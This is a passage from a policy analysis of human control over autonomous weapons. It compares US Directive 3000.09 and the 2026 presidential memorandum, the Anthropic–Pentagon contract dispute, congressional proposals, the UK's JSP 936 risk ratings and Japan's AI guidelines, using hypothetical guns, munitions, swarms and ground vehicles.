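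Each country currently applies its own rules. The American and British standards and Australia's requirement for a suitable control model are all loose enough to allow the same payload, but they could lead to different settings. One navy might require an operator to confirm each target, while another might let the machine proceed unless someone objects. If vehicles from both navies patrolled together and exchanged data, operators in one navy could receive an unconfirmed classification from the other and assume that a person had checked it.

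The partners also differ in how they test and certify software. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic list assurance standards, legal requirements and the division of responsibility among the difficulties of developing AI with allies in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Suppose the imaginary listening device were a shared payload and American engineers retrained it after a patrol in the North Pacific. The Australian capability manager would have to decide whether to accept the update, but the recordings used to retrain the device might be too secret to share.

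Refusing the update would leave the two navies with different versions, which might classify the same ship differently. Accepting it without the evidence would make the manager accountable for risks that only the Americans understood. The three governments could avoid this choice by agreeing in advance which test results must accompany every update, including results from waters where Australia expects to use the device. They could also let Australian testers run their own recordings through the new software, which would reveal some of its weaknesses without exposing the American data.

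The Cove describes the same problem from the commander's side. In its ninety-second scenario, the Australian officer has to ask a legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article says that in practice Australians follow whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. The 2026 policy still requires an identifiable Australian official to answer for Defence's use of AI. If an ally owns the tool and Australia never bought it, there may be no Australian design authority, sponsor or manager who knows its limitations, and that officer may be the only Australian left to answer for its use.

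## The US standard of human judgement and senior approval

When an Australian officer uses an American weapon or targeting tool, the US standard that applies is largely Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Most of its controls apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Designers must allow for human judgement, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before forces can use them. Commanders have less freedom than under Vine's concept, because they may not use a weapon with more autonomy than was approved.

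### Which text is in force

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the "Secretary of War" 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required annual reviews after that. (The Pentagon now uses "Department of War" as a secondary name, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.) In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the directive of January 2023 is still the current public text.

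The memorandum gives few clues about what should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but does not mention the standard of human judgement. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

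However, the memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that for a munition out of radio contact, yet the 2023 directive allows such munitions if officials approve them. Whoever drafts the update will have to reconcile that definition with the demand for speed. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

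### What the standard requires

The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", governs the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive's glossary defines minor terms such as "operating state", but not "appropriate". In practice, the senior officials decide what is appropriate for the weapons they review, and the armed services decide for the other weapons they develop.

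The standard does not require a human in the loop. The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and attack targets without further human action, and provides a procedure for approving them, which would make no sense if a person had to authorise every attack. Before development, officials check that people can exercise judgement in the weapon's "envisioned planning and employment processes", so some of that judgement can come during planning. A commander might study a stretch of desert, establish that no civilians are there, and send a munition to hunt for radars for 20 minutes. That could satisfy the standard even though no one sees the radar before the munition hits it.

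The United States argues that the right level of human judgement changes with the environment. This is a good reason to vary the type of judgement but a weaker reason to set no minimum. Because the directive sets no minimum, outsiders cannot easily show that a weapon falls short of the standard.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself but is designed to let an operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

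These categories roughly match the Australian levels of a human who starts the loop, is on the loop or is in the loop. The match is poor for "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch. The Pentagon classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets they selected. The person is in the loop when choosing the target but may have no influence afterwards.

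A semi-autonomous weapon's software may also find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones selected and time the shot. The operator only has to decide which targets to attack.

The directive accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. An operator who points to six tanks on a screen has therefore selected the targets, whereas the weapon makes the selection if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a particular model.

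The word "intended" makes a weapon's classification depend on people's plans as well as on engineering. Just Security describes the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone whose manufacturer says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described its possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which the manufacturer disputes. The same drone could fit either category, so outsiders would need to know how its users had set it up to classify it.

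### Two rounds of approval

Three officials must all approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one of the country's most senior military officers, review it both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

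| What they check | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated that it is possible |
| Limits | The weapon will keep to the intended time, area and other limits, or else stop or ask an operator | Operators can understand the weapon and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off |
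| Risk | The design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct faults quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

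A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military planners advises the officials. Everyone involved works for the government, mostly in the Pentagon, and the directive does not require them to publish their decisions.

Engineers can do a good deal of work before the first approval, because "formal development" begins only after early design and technology work. The second approval applies to weapons for operational use, not to experiments or exercises, but a prototype that the Pentagon sends into combat counts as fielded.

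An approved weapon that is later modified needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. This test is more specific than the Australian phrase "materially modified". The retrained munition that learned to find launchers under netting could need a new review because both its algorithm and the enemy's countermeasures had changed, but someone would still have to decide whether the difference was substantial.

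Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or too numerous to handle one by one;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

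Both exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. The third exemption is new. In 2012 the US Department of Defense exempted defensive weapons only when they protected crewed ships and bases, and it expressly barred them from selecting humans as targets.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also leaves out anything that is not a weapon system, which may be the most important gap. Software that picks targets and passes them to an ordinary missile could shape an attack more than the missile does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Australia's 2026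 policy avoids this problem because it covers AI in any role, but its requirements are much less specific.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the reviewing officials. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived, but the 2023 version dropped that restriction. The change may matter little, because a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review their weapons. A waiver leaves the testing rules and the standard of human judgement in place, and mainly means that no senior official outside the service has to confirm that the service has met them. Legislative text summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

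### A gun, a munition and a swarm

A warship's defensive gun has an automatic mode that picks out incoming missiles and fires at them. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, however simple its rules are. If the crew can stop it, it is operator-supervised. It needs no senior review because it protects a crewed ship from a fast attack and shoots only at objects. The Navy must still test it, review it legally and give the crew usable controls.

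The exemption covers only this use of the gun, so a commander who wanted to use automatic mode to attack targets on shore would first need the senior officials' approval. Speedboats with people aboard are a harder case. A boat is equipment, but the gun would also kill the crew, and the 2023 wording is less explicit about this than the old ban on selecting humans. If the gun were on an uncrewed vessel, its supervisor might be hundreds of kilometres away. If jamming cut the link, nobody could supervise the gun, and the directive does not specify whether it would still qualify as operator-supervised.

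The second weapon is a loitering munition that searches an area for military vehicles of a certain type and attacks any it finds. The operator chooses a type of vehicle rather than particular vehicles, so the munition is autonomous. It is used for attack rather than defence, so no exemption applies and it needs both rounds of approval. Adding an operator who could cancel an attack would not change this, because the exemptions for supervised weapons that use lethal force cover only defence.

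The manufacturer could avoid the senior review by requiring an operator to choose each vehicle the munition attacks, which would make it semi-autonomous. If the munition also had a mode for choosing its own targets, the officials would still have to review it. The rule is harder to apply when the software could choose targets but nobody intends to use it that way. Read literally, the directive exempts such a munition until someone decides to use that ability. This gives companies and programme managers a reason to describe their weapons as semi-autonomous, and Just Security warns that contractors will use whatever terms win contracts.

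Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and attacks them, and arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive weapon of this kind, and it found no reports of one in use. But the directive does not ban them, and the Pentagon has not publicly denied having any. One American project, Whiplash, aims to build armed autonomous jet skis that might eventually meet the definition.

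In the hardest case, also from Just Security, reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

At launch this was a semi-autonomous attack, because the commander had selected a particular formation. If the drones or another sensor had tracked every tank continuously, the drones could still attack the tanks the commander chose. But if they lost track of those tanks and began searching for anything that looked like a tank, they would be selecting targets by type, and the swarm would be acting as an autonomous weapon without approval for that use. A tank they found might belong to another unit, or its crew might be trying to surrender.

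The swarm's designers could program it to stop or contact an operator once the tank formation broke up. They could also seek approval for it as an autonomous weapon from the start, so that officials would examine how it searches for scattered tanks. Under the current text, a brigade commander could argue that the tanks remain the same "specific target group" as long as they stay within the original search area. According to Just Security, this arguably breaks the link with the original human judgement, and it is unclear how the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. The Pentagon could settle the question by adding that a group stops being specific when nobody can tell its members from other objects of the same type.

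The 2012 ban on picking new targets after losing contact would have helped if jamming had cut off the swarm, but the 2023 text has no such rule. Much of the old protection remains, because a weapon still cannot count as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to pick new targets alone. However, engineers could test whether a weapon met the old rule, whereas the current definition depends on what people intended.

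### Testing, limits and controls

Every weapon under the directive must undergo realistic testing, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must assess how it performs against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour caused by interactions between its parts. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. Changes made after the first operational tests need enough testing to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests.

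These rules address the problem of updates more directly than Vine's concept or Australia's 2026 policy does, but they do not define an acceptable level of error. Officials must reduce the chance and consequences of failures to "acceptable levels". The US Department of Defense adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets", which is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But without a defined limit, two review panels could accept very different error rates.

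Testing also needs money and staff. The independent testing office reviews test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons have met the standards. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Such a cut could weaken human control even if the directive stays the same.

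A weapon must stay within the limits its users intend. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or seek operator input, though a munition out of contact with its operator can only stop. The 2012 text applied this rule only to time limits, but it now also covers area and other conditions.

The directive sets no maximum for any of these limits. A commander who plans a six-hour search over a thousand square kilometres has set limits, but they are far looser than the ICRC would accept.

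Under the rules on controls, a trained operator must be able to see which actions the weapon will take and which are left to a person, check its status, and switch functions on and off. In the swarm case, the screen should show that the drones have lost the original formation and are waiting for instructions. If it showed only "mission in progress", the operator would not know there was a decision to make.

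The directive also applies the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This is straightforward for the ship's gun, but a munition that cannot receive signals would need a built-in way to end its own mission. That helps only if its software detects that something has gone wrong.

### The dispute with Anthropic

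In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

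Anthropic's condition was stricter than the government's policy. Under the directive, officials can approve a fully autonomous weapon, whereas the company would not let its models run one. The new "any lawful use" terms are also looser than the directive, which is an internal policy that adds requirements to the law. If the Pentagon dropped those requirements, suppliers who had accepted those terms would have no contractual ground for objecting.

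The June memorandum extended this approach across the national security agencies. Companies must not be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The White House bases its argument on authority, describing an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. A company is outside that chain, and its managers could withdraw a tool during an operation they know little about. The memorandum also forbids suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule strengthens human control because an undisclosed update could change how a weapon recognises its targets.

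Critics think the memorandum removes protections without replacing them. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). On weapons, the government is right that a supplier's contract is a poor place to set limits on force, since each company could set different ones. But its argument would be more convincing if firm public rules replaced the contract terms. The current rules are a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite by itself.

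Some of the opposition concerns the safety of American troops. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American service members. If an accident would lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases or airspace, an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse such risks. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new office for such weapons, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

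### Rules proposed in Congress

Congress could write parts of the directive into law so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence policy bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to make it more specific.

As Liang describes the draft, weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack. They would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, send their controllers enough data to monitor them, and record the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

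These requirements would change little for the ship's gun, which already has a supervising crew. The loitering munition is a much harder case. If supervision means continuous contact, the draft would rule out most munitions that search for targets on their own where communications are jammed, but it would allow them if a time limit set before launch is enough. The committee probably did not intend a ban, because in the same draft it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

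The record-keeping rule may be the most useful in the case of the scattered tanks. Investigators could see whether the drones had followed the original vehicles or matched new ones to a stored description. The records would make it harder for a commander to claim that the swarm had attacked only the selected formation, though they would not save anyone during the attack.

The draft's only absolute prohibition is on using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on using AI to help choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

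The House version is weaker. It tells the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Supporters of leaving the details to the Pentagon can argue that technology changes faster than legislation, so detailed rules could soon be out of date. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for robust safeguards in the law itself. Its case has become stronger since the White House ordered annual reviews of the directive, because a policy that officials reopen every year gives little assurance that its safeguards will last.

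On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the bill. The House released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The June rules do not bind the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

### A command for autonomous warfare

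On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest normally in use. Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the aim is to correct an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems. Myers and Tucker (2026) write in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own component of the new command.

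The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command begin limited operations by 1 October, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, and the Senate Armed Services Committee supported a similar one in its summary of the June bill. The officials in charge of the project believe that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

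The approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly, and to win "the cost exchange" by making an enemy spend more than the United States does. It does not mention human control. A single headquarters could still improve control by giving operators from different services the same training and similar screens, and by collecting accident reports that might otherwise stay within separate programmes. But a commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly and cheaply has little incentive to delay one for more tests.

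The directive applies to the whole department, so it would cover the new command. Combatant commanders need specific approval to use any weapon that is not exempt. But Hegseth wants this command to have "service-like authorities", which could let it buy weapons as the Army or Navy does. The directive makes the service secretaries, the head of special operations and the directors of defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and submitting weapons for review. That list does not include the commander of a new headquarters that develops its own drones, so the Pentagon would need to add the post when it updates the directive.

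## How the UK and Japan match human control to assessed risk

The American directive sorts weapons mainly by type, whereas Britain and Japan assess the risk of each project and apply stricter checks to riskier ones. Both countries also rule out weapons that work with no human involvement, so which weapons they exclude depends largely on what counts as involvement.

### Why Britain refused a single level of control

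The UK Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It set out this standard in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied the country's defence AI strategy. People can supervise such a weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand. An officer who confines a weapon to one valley for an hour could therefore meet the standard without watching it.

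One reason for not always requiring supervision was speed. To protect a ship against hypersonic missiles, the navy may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a person can react. Few people object to a machine shooting down a missile. But this example does little to justify loose control of a weapon that searches for vehicles to attack near a village, where waiting for a person is less risky and a mistake could do more harm.

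The ministry also thought that limits imposed early in a project would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compared AI to electricity. Engineers planning a large electrical system first decide what it should do, then address safety through design, manufacture and use. The comparison is a fair argument against banning AI from weapons outright, since the same software may be safe in one role and dangerous in another. But critics worry about AI selecting a weapon's targets, which electricity does not do.

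The ministry also wrote that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", and that a system can act quickly and accurately without much discretion.

The policy does set one limit, on weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement, which the ministry called "not acceptable". The ministry also said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. How much this rules out depends on what counts as context-appropriate involvement. If setting limits beforehand is enough, a weapon that fights for an hour without further human input may not be "fully autonomous" in the British sense, although the Pentagon would call it autonomous.

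In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, members of the British Stop Killer Robots campaign immediately welcomed the recognition that there are limits to what machines should do, but complained that the policy lacked detail. That September, a member of the House of Lords asked in a written question how the ministry would elaborate on the phrase, so that officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable.

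The UK Ministry of Defence had an AI ethics panel, whose members included Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, but the panel did not help write the policy on autonomous weapons. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2022) record that members discussed the "subtle change of focus" to context-appropriate human involvement at their July 2022 meeting. They regarded "bounded autonomy" as a key safeguard for systems that adapt. Such bounds are easier to check than human involvement because a tester can establish whether a machine stayed inside its permitted area.

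### Dividing the work between people and machines

British policy makes human-machine teaming the default way of using AI. The idea comes from Joint Concept Note 1/18, which the ministry's concepts and doctrine centre published in 2018. Its central argument is that the advantage will go to forces that best combine people and machines, more than to those with the best machines. Machines can quickly sort large amounts of data and do dangerous or repetitive work, while people are better at judging unfamiliar situations and can be held responsible.

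The British Army (2022) adopted the same idea in its approach to robotic and autonomous systems, subtitled *Generating Human-Machine Teams*. The Army issued both the document and its technical terms as drafts. Like Vine's Australian concept, the document does not require a project team to leave any particular job to a person.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires project teams to analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. They must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Teams must also involve users in design and testing, including after any retraining of the AI.

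British teams must set a separate level of control for each function of a real project, much as Vine did for his imaginary aircraft. The directive does not reserve any function for people, so a team could let the machine choose targets if the team could show that a person still controlled the effects.

### How JSP 936 rates a project

Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the current edition. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

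Every use of AI within the directive's scope must have an ethical risk rating, which combines how serious a harm would be with how likely it is. The assessment covers everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action. Teams assess the risks at the start and again when a material change to the project suggests they have changed. The rating determines who must approve the project.

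| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The ministry bases the level of approval on residual risk, the risk that would remain with all planned safeguards in place and "working as intended". This gives teams a reason to add safeguards, but it also lets a dangerous project avoid senior scrutiny if its safeguards look good on paper.

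AI used for "kinetic effects" (in practice, weapons) merits special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. The directive requires teams to refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". This wording is ambiguous, which is a particular problem for weapons. It could mean that teams must refer every weapons project, but read more literally, it covers only those with high risk ratings.

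The method for scoring seriousness and likelihood is in the second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of cards for teaching military AI ethics, says this part is not publicly available. Outsiders can therefore find out who approves a severe project, but not how its severity is determined.

### Who owns the risk, and what they must prove

The official in charge of a project manages most of its risks and refers the more serious ones to more senior officials. Each defence organisation also has a senior officer for responsible AI, who makes sure the organisation has suitable procedures and qualified people. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Royal Navy to the service that maps the seabed. These officers do not test or certify systems, or decide where forces use them. They have a broader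 role than Australia's accountable officers but are less directly involved with individual systems.

When a system moves from developers to users, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the system's risks. The 2022 policy adds that the person designated to take responsibility for a system should refuse it unless satisfied that they can control it in proportion to its risks.

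For every agreed setting, a project must explain where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If the setting changes, the team must re-examine the method of control. The team must also limit the AI's behaviour by place, time or function, and set performance targets for its operating conditions. Tests must cover difficult cases within those conditions and show that the system behaves safely outside them.

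The directive deals with updates better than Australia's 2026 policy does. After a system is retrained, testers must check its old abilities as well as its new ones, because learning to recognise one object may make it worse at recognising another. These checks would have found the weakness that the imaginary Australian munition developed after retraining.

The ministry must also halt development or use of an AI system if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage the risks. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until officials have reviewed it. The ministry must not adopt an AI system if nobody can gather enough evidence that it will work.

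However, the ministry expects outright refusals to be rare. It publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable weapons because it judges compliance by how a system does something rather than by what it does. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team can find a way.

The ministry needs suitably qualified staff to make these judgements, and in their statements to the ministry for 2025 the senior officers called the shortage of such staff their most significant challenge. In 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They concluded that the framework provides a foundation but still needs better methods, guidance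 and skills.

Some of that guidance now exists. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a Defence AI Centre handbook that advises developers, stage by stage, on how to meet the directive. The handbook should help teams produce better evidence, but it does not set out how much human control a weapon needs.

### The plans for faster targeting

Cole and Wilkinson (2026) reported in October, in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that Britain's new government has raised its ambitions for military AI. Much of the argument concerns the Digital Targeting Web, a £1 billion effort to connect sensors, weapons and the people who decide on attacks. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* describes it as a broad framework for joining up existing and future targeting systems. Project Asgard, one part of the web, uses AI to speed up lethal strikes, and its prototype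 included software that recommends targets.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out what the ministry wants from suppliers. Under one criterion, "Assume automation; prove trust", suppliers should design for operations at machine speed, write policy into the software as code, and keep records that nobody can alter. This fits the British standard, which accepts limits set in advance, but it moves much of the human judgement to people who turn policy into code and who may never see the battlefield.

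POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, gives a hypothetical example in which people still play a part during the attack. A warship detects drones approaching a British base and destroys some of them. The ship automatically sends its data to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. According to the ministry, the web will help people make and prioritise such decisions. The example concerns defence against drones, so it does not show how the web would handle an attack on a building that might contain civilians.

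The charity Action on Armed Violence objected to the British plans twice. In October, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) criticised secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raised concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

The complaint about records is especially serious for a risk-based system, because past harm is some of the best evidence of how likely a weapon is to harm civilians. If the ministry does not record that harm, assessors have to rely on trials and information from manufacturers. A "moderate" rating could then reflect missing casualty data rather than the actual level of risk.

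Computer Weekly names Oracle, BT, Faculty AI and Deloitte among the suppliers under the framework that will deliver most of Asgard. JSP 936 requires suppliers to demonstrate their competence and justify their confidence in any third-party software they use. The ministry needs enough experts of its own to check those claims, and it says it lacks them.

Other critics object to the programme's aim. Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* criticises Asgard for going too far in using AI for lethal targeting. A report summarised by UK Defence Journal warns that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time could displace human judgement. It also found that British officials disagree about how much the targeting web changes, and that one senior policymaker sees little difference from the targeting policy of recent decades.

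In December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems had already raised similar concerns, telling the government to "proceed with caution". It also asked for an official definition of an autonomous weapon, which the government declined to adopt. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers welcomed the committee's analysis, pointed to the 2022 strategy and ethical principles, and said the government's approach was already cautious.

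As further assurance, the ministry now publishes an account of how its organisations apply the policy, and it says that novel, higher-risk or contentious uses of AI may need approval at very senior levels, including from ministers. The account gives no ratings for individual weapons, so it does not show whether anyone has referred the targeting software to a minister. Teams might also rate each sensor, recommendation tool and weapon in the web as a moderate risk when the combination poses a severe one. JSP 936 tells teams to consider failures that spread between systems, but someone has to be responsible for rating the whole web.

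### Japan's two categories

Japan's population is ageing and its armed forces struggle to recruit. In July 2024 its Ministry of Defence published a basic policy that presented AI as a way to manage with fewer people. The policy's priorities included finding and identifying targets and operating uncrewed equipment. In June 2025 the ministry published guidelines for applying AI responsibly in the research and development of defence equipment.

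The Japanese procedure has three steps. Officials first classify the equipment as high-risk or low-risk, according to how much the AI's judgement affects the equipment's destructive power. A missile that uses AI to identify its target is high-risk, while software that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes is low-risk.

High-risk equipment then goes through a legal and policy review. The ministry checks that the project can comply with international and domestic law, including humanitarian law, and that people will be suitably involved. It will not develop equipment that fails these tests, and it rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

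In the technical review that follows, reviewers ask whether human responsibility is clear, whether operators will understand the system, and whether its developers have dealt with bias. They also examine whether others can verify how it works, and whether it is reliable and safe. These questions are close to the five British principles, since both ministries drew on ideas that allied governments had been discussing for years.

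The important difference is that the Japanese ministry settles the legal and policy questions before it assesses technical performance, so a machine's accuracy cannot make up for a lack of human involvement. British teams also need legal advice from the start, but they must balance the directive's ethical principles against one another and against military needs.

Japan's two categories are easier to understand than the UK's five ratings, but they are cruder. The same high-risk label covers a defensive missile over open sea and an armed robot in a city. Reviewers have to account for that difference later, when they decide what kind of human involvement is enough. Neither country uses a single rule for that decision.

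### An armed ground vehicle in both systems

Suppose both armies want the same uncrewed vehicle, which has a cannon and software that recognises enemy armoured vehicles. In its normal mode, an operator confirms each target before the cannon fires. In its second mode, used when jamming cuts the link to the operator, it may attack any armoured vehicle it recognises inside a marked area for 30 minutes.

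A British team would begin with the risk rating. In trials, the software might mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle once in every 100 sightings. If the operator catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, the vehicle would wrongly attack one tractor in 1,000. That might lower the normal mode's rating from severe to moderate, and move the decision from the ministry's senior officials to the Army. If tired operators catch only half of the mistakes, the vehicle would wrongly attack one tractor in 200, five times as many. The rating would still be moderate, because it was based on operators catching nine out of ten.

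The directive requires teams to assess every mode, and the second mode has no operator to catch mistakes. A careful team would probably rate its risk as severe and refer it to the second permanent secretary or a minister. Either could refuse the mode or accept the marked area and the 30-minute limit as context-appropriate human involvement, perhaps on condition that forces use it only in areas that civilians have left.

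Japan would almost certainly class the vehicle as high-risk from the start, because its software helps to decide what the cannon hits. The legal and policy reviewers would probably accept the normal mode but have more trouble with the second mode. If they saw the second mode as a lethal weapon with no human involvement, they would have to reject it, and the team could continue only by removing that mode. If they counted the officer who marks the area as involved, the mode could go on to the technical review.

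| Problem with the vehicle | What Britain could do | What Japan could do |
|---|---|---|
| It fires without an operator's approval | Refuse approval, or accept limits on area and time as human involvement | Reject it at the legal and policy review, if reviewers find no human involvement |
| It often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles | Require better results, or drop the AI if the evidence stays too weak | Hold it back at the technical review |
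| Nobody can say who is responsible for its attacks | Refuse to accept it into service | Hold it back at the technical review |
| It begins to misbehave after entering service | Withdraw it until officials have reviewed it | Rely on other rules, because the guidelines concern research and development |

Britain has more opportunities than Japan to stop the vehicle, including after it enters service. If the Army moved it from open farmland to the edge of a town, the team would have to examine the method of control again. An Article 36 legal review could also restrict the vehicle or keep it out of service. Japan has fewer opportunities under these guidelines, but its legal and policy review comes before the ministry has spent so much on the vehicle that it would be hard to cancel.

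This flexibility lets officials allow the second mode in an evacuated valley and forbid it in a suburb, which a single rule for all armed vehicles could not do. They can also tighten the controls after an accident without waiting for new legislation.

But a soldier, a manufacturer or a civilian cannot be sure from either procedure whether such a vehicle may fire without a person's approval. That depends on an assessment that the public will probably never see, and two groups of officials could reach different conclusions from the same trials. Under the American directive, the second mode would at least clearly need senior approval.

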